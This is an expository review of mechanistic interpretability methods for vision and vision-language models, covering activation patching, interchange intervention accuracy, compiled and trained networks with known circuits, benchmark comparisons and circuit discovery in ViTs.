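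The result also depends on the direction of copying. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes restoring a damaged run from damaging an intact one. In one example, a neuron needs input from two other components. Restoring the neuron alone recovers the right answer, but restoring either input alone does not. Damaging any of the three destroys the answer. A researcher who only restored components, one at a time, would therefore find the neuron and miss its inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that researchers often call a component that passes such a test "the" mechanism, although another pathway might have the same effect.

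### Predicting the result of a swap

An interchange intervention uses the same copying in a stricter test. The researcher writes down an algorithm, states which activations hold each of its variables, and works out what the algorithm would output if one variable took its value from another image. When the researcher copies the matching activations from that image, the model should produce the same output.

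For the two circles, the proposed algorithm might read each object's colour and shape, compare the colours, compare the shapes, and answer "same" if both match. The researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold the first object's colour. If the network actually stores whole objects, the copy will bring the shape along too. The base image shows a red circle and a blue circle:

| First object in the source image | Answer if only the colour moves | Answer if the whole object moves |
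|---|---|---|
| Blue square | Same | Different |
| Blue circle | Same | Same |
| Red triangle | Different | Different |

Only the blue square distinguishes between the two algorithms. If its neighbour in the source image were another blue square, the source's answer would be "same", and copying that answer would look like copying a colour. Using a green star as the neighbour avoids this ambiguity because it makes the source's answer "different".

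The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps for which the model and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>(*b*,*s*)</sub> **1**[*M*(*b*; *h* ← *h*(*s*)) = *A*(*b*; *v* ← *v*(*s*))].

Here *b* is the base image, *s* is the source image and *N* is the number of pairs. *M* is the model with activations *h* copied from the source, and *A* is the algorithm with variable *v* copied from the source. The bracket counts as 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that IIA is ordinary accuracy if base and source are always the same image. With different images, IIA can be lower than accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is right on all four possible inputs but has an IIA of 81.25%, because 6 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong output.

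The score depends on which swaps the dataset contains, and the theory doesn't specify them, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes. If the three rows of the table were equally common, a network that stores whole objects would score 67% as an implementation of the wrong algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) counted only swaps that should change the answer, which would lower this network's score to 50%. A test containing only cases like the blue square would give it 0%.

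A network may also spread colour over many units, each of which helps to represent other things. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) deals with this by learning a rotation *R* of the activation vector, after which a few coordinates should hold the variable. The researcher copies those coordinates and rotates back:

*ĥ* = *R*<sup>−1</sup>[(*I* − *D*)*Rh*(*b*) + *DRh*(*s*)],

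where *I* is the identity matrix and *D* is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for the rest. The method, distributed alignment search, trains *R* to make the swaps succeed, so researchers have to measure IIA on new pairs.

### Same or different?

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) ran this two-object test on ViTs. They combined 16 shapes with 16 colours and placed two objects on a white background, each entirely within one 32-pixel patch or a block of four smaller ones. This avoided having to assign objects that only partly cover a patch. After further training on 6,400 of these pictures, a CLIP model judged 99.3% of new ones correctly.

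In CLIP's early layers, the team could copy an object's colour and shape separately. The base and source images had the same correct answer, so copying a finished answer could not have produced the change. As a control, they copied from the wrong object in the source image, which worked no better than chance. These results suggest that CLIP compares colour and shape separately rather than comparing whole objects. From layer 5 on, the swaps stopped working. Around the same depth, attention shifted from patches of the same object to patches of the other one, which is consistent with the network first representing the objects and then comparing them.

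A harder task showed that a probe can accurately read a relation from layers where changing it has little effect on the model's answer. Each picture contained two pairs of objects. The objects in a pair were either the same or different, and the model had to decide whether both pairs had the same relation. A probe could read each pair's relation almost perfectly from layer 5 to the end of the network. But when Lepori and colleagues added the probe's "different" direction to the model's representation of a matching pair, the answer changed reliably only at layer 5.

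The team also tested both models, without further training, on 1,024 realistic renderings of objects on a table. CLIP was right on 93.9% and DINOv2 on 48.0%, slightly below chance, although both models' attention shifted from within objects to between them. The shift therefore isn't enough for a correct comparison, and the attention maps alone don't show that CLIP compares real-looking objects the way it compares flat shapes.

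Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, found a similar sequence in VLMs. The models were given two example images with a shared pattern, such as small, large, small. They then chose between an image with the same pattern in new shapes and one that reused the old objects in a different pattern. In the better-performing Qwen3.5 models, early layers represented images as similar if they shared objects, and later layers if they shared a pattern. When Gemma-4-26B answered directly, setting three of its attention heads to zero cut its accuracy from 100% to 50%, which is chance. With those heads still at zero, its accuracy returned to 100% when it reasoned step by step before answering, so it can also do the task without them.

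The function of those three heads is less certain. Minegishi and colleagues found them by patching between two versions of a trial, with the candidate images, labelled A and B, swapped. The swap also changes the correct letter, so a head that merely passes on "A" or "B" would show an effect too. However, removing these heads hurt performance more than removing random ones on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles answered with coloured grids rather than letters, which is some evidence that the heads do more than pass on a letter.

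### Which square is on the left?

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used swaps to find where VLMs represent the order of objects. "Binding" here means linking an object to its properties and position. The simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row or column, with a prompt such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is", which the model completes with one word. A second set replaces the squares with coloured shapes, and a third with objects such as apples and bells.

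The team tested five models: Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4b and Pixtral-12B. They generally used 100 pairs per setting and kept only pairs for which the model answered both prompts correctly. Pixtral was right on 55% of the square pictures, so they had only 50 pairs for it, and its results come from a subset on which it did unusually well.

Their first experiment copied the vector at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, from a run on a source picture into a run on a base picture. Suppose the base picture shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the question is about the left one. The source picture has other colours, and its question is about the right square, which is black. If the copied vector holds nothing relevant, the answer will stay "red". If it holds the position asked about, the answer will be "blue", and if it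 holds the colour, "black". In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer was red for layers 0 to 19, blue for layers 20 to 22 and black after that. The model appears to find the position first and then look up its colour. All five models showed the same sequence, at different depths.

To find where the positions come from, Cui and colleagues edited the vectors that the vision encoder passes to the language model. In Qwen2-VL-7B these form a 12 by 12 grid, and each coloured square covers 2 by 2 of its patches. The source picture had the red and blue squares swapped relative to the base picture. The team copied the red square's vectors from the right of the source to the left of the base, and the blue square's vectors from the left of the source to the right of the base. Each square in the base kept its colour, but its vectors now came from the opposite side of the source. If the model gets the order from these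 vectors, it should answer "blue" instead of "red".

They tried this in two ways. Object patching copied only the patches over the two squares and did not reliably change the answer at any layer. Strip patching also copied the background above and below each square, in a strip four patches wide. It switched the answer to the opposite square from the start until about layer 24, by which point the language model had moved the information to the end of the prompt. Information about left-right order was therefore spread over the background as well as the objects.

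The team then removed this information by replacing each square's vectors with those of the same square shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background with that of an empty picture. The table shows that accuracy fell in most cases. Chance is 33%, and the first number in each cell is the accuracy on intact pictures.

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
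| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

After the encoder's order information was removed, object patching in layers 11 to 20 did flip Qwen2-VL-7B's answers. Cui and colleagues conclude that the language model builds its own record of the order over the object patches, mainly as a backup. Patching the intact model would not have revealed this record.

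Two models departed from this pattern. In Qwen3-VL-8B, strip patching worked only from the first layer of the language model onward, probably because encoder features are also fed directly into the language model's early layers. In Pixtral, strip patching worked only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers where object patching worked after the removal. Pixtral's language model thus seems to compute the order itself, using little order information from the encoder.

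### What labels for the objects alone would have missed

A researcher with labels only for the objects would probably have tested only those patches. Cui and colleagues trained a linear probe on the object patches of 90 pictures to predict left, middle or right, and it was almost perfect on 30 new ones. That result would have suggested that the object patches hold the order. Object patching would then have suggested that the model doesn't use the encoder's order information, and the researcher might have concluded that the language model works out the order on its own. The team found the strips only because they also applied the probe to patches that a segmentation mask would label as background.

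However, strip patching replaces far more of the picture. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the two strips contain 96 of the 144 patches, compared with 8 for the two squares. General damage is still an unlikely explanation, because the answer changed to the predicted colour. The failure of object patching is harder to interpret. Object patching leaves squares with vectors from one side of a picture surrounded by background from the other side, so the model may be using the squares' information but giving more weight to the background. Swapping the background alone would help show how much each contributes.

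The strips also have a simpler explanation. The squares always appeared in the same places, so the third object was always on the right side of the picture. Gemma's encoder adds a learned position vector to each patch at the start, but background patches can't hold information about the squares until the first attention layer. Even before that layer, the probe gave the correct label a probability of 0.90 in the background of the matching column and 0.20 elsewhere, so it must have been using the patch's position.

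To separate order from location, the team drew the row in two places, so that the rightmost square of one row had the same location as the leftmost square of the other. A probe trained on both layouts learned to tell these squares apart, which it could not have done from location alone. But a probe trained on one layout did badly on the other, with at most 10% accuracy in Gemma and 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B. In another swap, order and location predicted different colours, and both colours received substantial probability. The encoder's signal therefore seems to mix order and location, while the language model's backup mostly tracks order.

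### From squares to photographs

The difference between object and strip patching held when the team put the synthetic objects on 15 real backgrounds, and when they used 1,074 composite pictures made from *What'sUp*, a set of photographs of objects placed beside each other. These composites look more natural but are still controlled scenes, because patching needs pairs that differ in one respect.

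The team had no such pairs for ordinary photographs from COCO, so they added the probe's position directions to every image patch and checked whether this corrected mistakes about left and right or above and below. It corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's failures and 40.2% of Gemma's, while random directions corrected 13.1% and 9.6%. This suggests that the probe's directions also carry spatial information in natural images.

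The size of the benefit is less clear, because these figures use the best strength for each photograph, which a user could not know in advance. They also leave out any answers that the change made worse. With one fixed strength and every question asked again, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%. Even a large improvement would show that the models can use a stronger signal, but a swap between matched images gives better evidence of how they normally work.

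### Activations that no image produces

Copying activations can create a combination that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a network's activations for one class all lie within a circle of radius *r* around zero. One image gives the point (*r*, 0) and another gives (0, *r*). Copying the first coordinate from the first point into the second gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the circle, about 41% further from zero than its edge.

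This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate normally inactive parts of the network. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which a positive score means class A. Two units respond to natural examples of class A. A third computes max(0, *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>3</sub> − *h*<sub>4</sub>), which is zero for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to an example of class B changes its vector from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then classifies the example as A, as the researcher predicted, but only because the third unit is now active, while the two units that normally respond to class A remain at zero.

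Patching real models may have similar effects. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers used an image generator to remove an object from a photograph, then copied activations from the original. Many attention heads had a negative effect, which the researchers take as a sign that some activations from one image are incompatible with the other. Copying every vector in a layer would avoid this, but the model would then give the same answer as it does for the original photograph. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the altered activations are from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts.

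### When several algorithms pass

A perfect IIA doesn't prove that only one algorithm fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks to compute XOR, the smallest version of the same-different task, which outputs 1 if two binary inputs differ. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, check whether the reverse is true, and output 1 if either check succeeds.

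In a network with two hidden layers of three units each, the team tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to the activations with a perfect IIA, including matches for both algorithms. Larger networks had more matches, and networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer. These networks are far simpler than a ViT, and nobody can list every match in a large model. Still, the result means that researchers should test plausible rival algorithms as well as their favourite. It is also a reason to try methods on networks whose circuit is known in advance.

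The risk grows with the researcher's freedom to search for a match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can match any network perfectly if the researcher may transform the activations in any way. In its experiments, even networks with random weights reached nearly perfect IIA. Lepori and colleagues allowed only rotations, which worked less well on several ViTs trained in other ways, so their method does not always succeed. Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful check, as it is for probes.

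### Pairs that change two things

Even a successful swap can mislead if the images differ in more ways than intended. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes pairs from photographs by flipping them horizontally and exchanging "left" and "right" in the answers. The models performed about equally well on both versions, but a flip moves everything in the scene and mirrors any writing. An effect could therefore come from the position of an object that the question doesn't mention.

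The blue and yellow bananas also differ in two ways, in their colour and in whether a model would expect that colour from memory. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the picture fixed and changes only the prompt, which asks for either the colour shown or the usual colour. Its swaps test which source of information the model's answer reflects, whereas swaps between two bananas test where the model represents what is in the picture.

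Some variables are hard to separate even in a synthetic scene. Adding a dot raises both the number of dots and the total dark area, so researchers studying a counting circuit could mistake one for the other. A generator can provide one set of pairs in which the number changes but smaller dots keep the total area constant, and another in which the area changes but the number doesn't. If the activations being tested represent the number, copying them from one image in a pair to the other should change the model's answer in the first set but not in the second.

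## Models whose mechanism is known in advance

If a circuit-finding method reports that an apple-counting network is measuring the amount of red, image labels can't show whether the method is wrong. To test the method, a researcher can choose a network's mechanism in advance and compare it with what the method finds. Researchers have set the mechanism by compiling a program into a network's weights, training a network to follow a chosen algorithm, and planting a shortcut in the training images.

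### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation applied to each position separately becomes a feed-forward layer, and one that selects other positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

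One of their programs reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program has three lines:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives each x a 1 and every other letter a 0.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions.

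Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations and lists the values each variable can take. It translates every operation into a feed-forward block or an attention head, then assigns these to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. It gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream and outputs a full set of weight matrices.

In the compiled network, each position holds 14 numbers, 12 of which encode the input. The other two hold `is_x`, which the first feed-forward layer writes, and `frac_prevs`, which the second attention layer writes. The remaining two layers do nothing. A circuit-finding method should therefore return one feed-forward layer and one attention head.

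Probe results need more careful interpretation, even when the mechanism is known. The variable `is_x` is empty until the first feed-forward layer has run, but the input already encodes the letter at each position, so a probe for "x" would succeed at every layer. The information is present throughout, but the program shows that a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the network had computed `is_x` before the first feed-forward layer.

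Most weights in a compiled network are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into the same dimensions. To make their compiled networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues learned a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all other weights fixed. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original had a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Compression had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described the network exactly.

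### Training a network to follow an algorithm

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gets more realistic weights by training the network normally while also constraining its mechanism. The method starts from an algorithm and a map that assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a network component, such as an attention head. Most of the algorithms come from compiled Tracr networks. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, so some heads have no assigned role.

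Training reduces three errors. Let *b* be a base input with correct answer *y<sub>b</sub>*, *s* a source input, *M* the network and *A* the algorithm:

- **Behaviour:** *M*(*b*) should equal *y<sub>b</sub>*.
- **Assigned components:** *M*(*b*; *h* ← *h*(*s*)) should equal *A*(*b*; *v* ← *v*(*s*)), where component *h* holds variable *v*. This is the interchange intervention from the previous section, used as a training signal.
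- **Spare components:** *M*(*b*; *u* ← *u*(*s*)) should still equal *y<sub>b</sub>* for any component *u* without a variable.

The third condition is new. Without it, two spare components (those outside the intended circuit) might add *x* and −*x* to the output. These cancel in normal use and when a researcher swaps an assigned component, but swapping only one of the spare components changes the output. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without this condition, spare components did affect the output. When they included it, they trained until the networks passed every swap, whether of an assigned or a spare component, on held-out data.

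Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed for GPT-2. As a further check, the team replaced components with their average activation, and only those in the circuit mattered. When the team set components to zero instead, some outside the circuit mattered too. A component outside the circuit can still contribute a constant that later layers rely on. The team concedes that the circuits may not be "entirely true", though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The training also fixes only which heads and layers carry which variables, not how the heads compute them.

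Because the true connections are known, researchers can score a method like a classifier. The method ranks all connections by importance, and the AUC measures how well the ranking separates the circuit's connections from the rest. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 networks. ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, did better than subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004), which learns a mask over components. In an earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, the two performed about equally.

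Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, did poorly. A version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but 16 networks may be too few to reveal a modest difference.

### Planting a shortcut in the images

Tracr and InterpBench networks read sequences of symbols. For image models, researchers have more often fixed only the cue that the network relies on, by controlling its training pictures. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduced CLEVR-Hans, a dataset made with the CLEVR generator. It has a three-class version with 13,500 images and a seven-class version with 31,500. Each class has a rule, such as that the scene must contain a large cube and a large cylinder. But in the training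 pictures the large cube is always grey, so a network can learn to look for large grey cubes. Researchers can check whether it did by testing it on scenes with large cubes of other colours.

Heatmaps have difficulty distinguishing reliance on colour from reliance on shape when both occupy the same pixels. Stammer and colleagues illustrate the problem with ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour during training. A simple network reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures but only 23% on test pictures with the colours shuffled or inverted. With ten digits, a network that used colour alone would get about 10% at most, so this one relied mainly but not entirely on colour. It classified a zero in the colour of the training nines as a nine, and the Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted the zero. The heatmap correctly located the source of the answer and would score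 well against a mask of the digit, but it did not show that the network was using the colour.

A drop in accuracy on CLEVR-Hans is unlikely to be due only to the changed pictures being harder. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) describes a system that was given the correct rules as logic programs and scored above 98% on every split of the three-class version, so the pictures clearly contain what a model needs to apply the rules.

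A researcher knows much less about a network's mechanism after planting a shortcut in its training data than after compiling the network from a program. If a network fails on blue cubes, the researcher knows that it relied on grey, but not where it represents colour or how it combines colour with size. This is enough to refute a method that reports reliance on shape alone, but not to score a circuit. The researcher also has to test each network separately, because training doesn't guarantee that a network will take the shortcut.

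### A benchmark with one known circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, present the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares many methods on the same models and tasks. They built it for language models, and it contains no images. It has four main tasks:

- **Indirect object identification:** after reading that Mary and John went to a store and John gave an apple to someone, the model should name Mary (40,000 examples).
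- **Arithmetic:** adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits (about 75,000).
- **Simple multiple choice:** questions about an object's colour, with the answer stated in the prompt (260).
- **ARC:** multiple-choice science questions from school tests (about 7,500).

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small network that the team trained with the InterpBench method to do the first task using a known circuit.

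In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections or components. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones, at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and replaces the activations on all other connections with those from a counterfactual prompt, such as one with different names. For the four ordinary models, it then measures faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour the circuit preserves:

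*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)).

Here *m* is the gap between the scores of the two prompts' answers, *C* is the circuit, *N* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit produces the same gap as the full model. Two metrics combine the results across circuit sizes *k*. The circuit performance ratio, ∫ *f*(*C<sub>k</sub>*) d*k*, is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD), ∫ |1 − *f*(*C<sub>k</sub>*)| d*k*, is lower for circuits that behave like the full model, and 0 is best.

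For the small network, the benchmark instead reports the AUC against the true connections. The table compares the two kinds of score on the names task. "Average" and "counterfactual" refer to the activations that EAP substitutes during its search. The information flow routes method keeps connections where one component's output resembles the next one's input, without intervening on the model.

| Method | AUC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
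|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Mueller and colleagues name EAP-IG on inputs as the best method overall. This fairly summarizes the faithfulness scores, but five of the ten methods they tested did better than it against the known circuit. Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 and the worst against the known circuit. Information flow routes was barely more faithful than a random ranking on Qwen-2.5, but it matched EAP-IG on inputs against the known circuit.

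The two versions of EAP suggest one reason for the mismatch. On GPT-2, the version that uses counterfactual activations found far more faithful circuits than the version that uses average activations, but it had no advantage on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that the benchmark also substitutes counterfactual activations, which favors methods that search the same way. A high faithfulness score may therefore partly reflect how similar the method is to the benchmark's test.

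The known-circuit column is based on a single small network. Small differences in it mean little, since a random ranking should average 0.5 but scored 0.44 over three tries. The team also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow. Still, gaps as large as these are a good reason not to assume that a faithful circuit is the true one.

In the second track, a method must find where a model stores one variable of a proposed algorithm. For most tasks, the score is interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often replacing the variable's value with its value from another input produces the output the algorithm predicts. For example, the algorithm carries a one when adding 17 + 25, and replacing that carry with the zero from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation, generally did best. In Gemma-2, it averaged 95% across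 layers on the answer variable in a simple multiple-choice task, compared with 84% for selecting from the model's ordinary dimensions and 73% for selecting from SAE features. SAE features also failed to beat ordinary dimensions on most other variables.

On the carry variable, every method scored at chance in Gemma-2, and the best method reached only 65% in Llama-3.1, at its best layer. Mueller and colleagues suggest the models may not have this variable, or may store it in a form these methods can't find. Nobody knows how these models add, so the low scores could come from bad methods or from a wrong guess about the algorithm.

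### Are built networks too tidy?

One objection to testing on built networks is that they are too easy. In a Tracr network, a researcher can read each variable from single dimensions, which rarely works in a trained network. Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". InterpBench networks have more natural weights, but each does only one small task. Gupta and colleagues argue that this simplicity makes them a useful filter, because a method that can't recover the circuit in these networks won't find a faithful one in a large language model.

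Built networks may not be easier to interpret than real ones in every respect. Lindner and colleagues point out that some methods might depend on properties that only real models have. InterpBench may be an example, because its networks have very small gradients, possibly as a result of being trained until they passed every swap. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the small gradients hurt subnetwork probing and EAP. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, EAP with counterfactual activations got a CMD of 0.01 on Llama-3.1 for the task with the names, which tied for the best score. That doesn't prove that EAP found Llama's real circuit, but its failure on InterpBench didn't predict how well it would do on a large model. SAEs would face a different problem on built networks, since a network with one small task has too few features to need separating.

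If a method fails on a network built to have a known mechanism, that is strong evidence against the method only if the construction didn't cause the failure. Testing on networks built in several ways would help, because a quirk of one training procedure is unlikely to appear in all of them.

### Circuits in ordinary vision models

Nobody knows the true circuit of a ViT trained on photographs, so *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) judges circuits by faithfulness instead. Its method, Vi-CD, adapts ACDC to ViTs. For each class, it takes 128 photographs and a copy of each in which software has removed the object and filled in the background. It then feeds each connection in turn the activations from the copy, and drops the connection if the class score barely changes.

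In a standard ViT, the remaining circuits kept nearly all their accuracy on their class with fewer than 10% of the connections. They were about ten times smaller than equally accurate circuits from EAP-IG. But on InterpBench, ACDC and EAP-IG were about equally good at recovering true circuits, so a smaller circuit isn't necessarily more correct.

The choice of copies also limits what the circuits can contain. The background is nearly the same in both pictures, so connections that carry only background information make no difference and are left out of the circuits. Żukowska and colleagues intend this, because they want circuits for the object. But if the model recognises zebras partly by the grass, its zebra circuit will omit that part of the mechanism.

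When the team repeated the Vi-CD search with different photographs of the same class, the circuits had an IoU of 0.6 to 0.8, which means that circuits of equal size shared 75% to 89% of their connections. The team suggests that a model may have several overlapping circuits for the same behaviour, and that researchers should look for a distribution of plausible circuits rather than a single true one. Noise in the search would also produce partial overlap. Running Vi-CD repeatedly on a network with one known circuit would show how much of the variation comes from the method.

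Żukowska and colleagues also tested whether their circuits could be used to change a model's behaviour. Writing a word such as "orange" across a photograph can make CLIP name that word instead of the object. They found the circuits responsible and suppressed the effect of the text along their connections. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, but they had chosen the strength of the intervention to cut it by about 90%. It is more informative that accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. With text along the border, accuracy on clean photographs fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Suppressing the same number of connections outside the circuit stopped the attacks only after badly damaging the model.

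The controls were less clear in a second test, where CLIP had to match photographs with captions, some of which had added words for weapons. Suppressing the weapon circuits cut the rate at which CLIP retrieved the altered captions from 11.7% to about 5%. Suppressing random sets of connections of the same size cut it to about 9%, a reduction roughly 40% as large.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) focus on stability. They run an existing method 1,000 times on a class, leaving out each image with probability 0.6 in each run, and keep only the components that the method selects in more than 95% of runs. Their guarantee covers up to *r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋ changes to the images, where τ is the required share of runs and *p* is the probability of leaving an image out. With τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, *r* is 1, so adding, removing or replacing any one image leaves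 the certified components in place, with 99.9% confidence.

On ImageNet, the certified circuits in ResNet-101, a convolutional network, classified 95% of images correctly using 34% of the channels. The uncertified circuits reached 83% using 70% of the channels, and the full network reached 78%. In a vision transformer (ViT), certification changed the best accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

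It is odd for part of a network to be so much more accurate than the whole. Anani and colleagues think that certification removes channels that respond to misleading cues, but they test each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would therefore get a perfect score on crocodiles. The certified circuits scored 98% even on ImageNet-O, a test set of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes, which suggests that they often output their class when the picture doesn't show it. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how often this happens.

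The team also sets the removed channels to zero. In InterpBench, doing this changed the output even for components outside the known circuit. A stable method can still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake every time.

A vision transformer with a known circuit would allow a more direct test of both methods. Tracr supports attention in all directions, as in a ViT, but it requires a finite set of input symbols. Pictures made of flat-coloured squares, one per patch, would meet this requirement, and a program could compute the share of red patches much as the example above computes the share of x's. InterpBench's training procedure could then produce a version with more natural weights. Researchers could run both methods on it and count how many of the true components and connections each finds.

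## What simplified images gain and lose

A picture of three black dots on a white canvas contains very little that could confuse a model or a researcher. A program can draw it almost instantly, record the exact position of every dot, and add two more dots without changing anything else. In photographs, by contrast, crowded objects tend to overlap and stand in front of busy backgrounds. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) uses synthetic pictures because they let a researcher vary occlusion, texture, density and clutter separately.

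Simple pictures also have drawbacks. A model that learned from photographs has probably seen few white canvases with dots on them, and may process them unusually. Because the picture contains so little, the model or a probe may reach the answer through a shortcut. Even a correct account of how a model counts dots may not explain how it counts pigeons in a photograph.

### Counting dots, polygons and cats

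Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, measured both the benefits and the drawbacks on the same models. They made three sets of pictures, each with one to ten objects per picture:

- **Dots:** The program divides a white canvas of 336 by 336 pixels into 144 square cells, chooses some of them at random, and draws a black dot with a radius of 4 pixels in the middle of each. The test set has 2,000 pictures.
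- **Polygons:** The canvas is the same, but the objects are triangles, quadrilaterals, pentagons and hexagons in random colours. This test set also has 2,000 pictures.
- **Photorealistic objects:** An image generator, FLUX.1-dev, produced 180 pictures of cats, dogs, birds, cars, fish and people from prompts that stated the number. People then checked every picture.

The team asked three VLMs how many objects each picture contained. The table shows how often the answer was exactly right.

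| Model | Dots | Polygons | Photorealistic objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1% | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2% | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.1% | 33.3% | 54.3% |

Che and colleagues conclude that the models count realistic objects better than simple ones, and attribute this to their training images. All three models counted realistic objects better than polygons, but only two counted them better than dots. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 2.6 points higher on dots than on photorealistic objects. That difference could be due to chance, because a score based on 180 pictures is uncertain by about six points in either direction.

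The dots' small size and their position may also partly explain LLaVA's 24.1%, along with their unfamiliarity. Each dot covers about 50 of the 784 pixels in its cell. LLaVA's image encoder uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, half the width of a cell, so four patches meet at the middle of each cell and split the dot into quarters. Each quarter covers about 6% of its patch. A researcher could easily test whether this split matters by moving every dot seven pixels to the right and seven down, which would put it inside a single patch.

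### Following the count through the layers

Che and colleagues drew 100 matched pairs of dot pictures to find where Qwen2.5-VL-7B handles the count. A pair might have three dots in one picture and five in the other, in the same layout. They used activation patching on one group of positions at a time and counted how often the model's answer switched to the other picture's number.

Up to about layer 15, copying the activations at all the image positions reliably switched the answer. After that, this effect dropped sharply, while the effect of copying the activations at the last position in the prompt rose to a peak at layer 23. Copying the activations at the question's text positions had almost no effect. Che and colleagues conclude that the count moves from the image positions to the end of the prompt between layers 15 and 22.

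The result for the early layers is unsurprising, because the image positions there hold everything the language model has received about the picture, so copying all of them is much like swapping the pictures. The change around layer 15 is more informative. Qwen3-VL-8B and a fourth model, InternVL3.5-8B, showed the same shift in effect from the image positions to the last position in the prompt. In LLaVA, the image positions also lost their effect, but the last position did not gain it.

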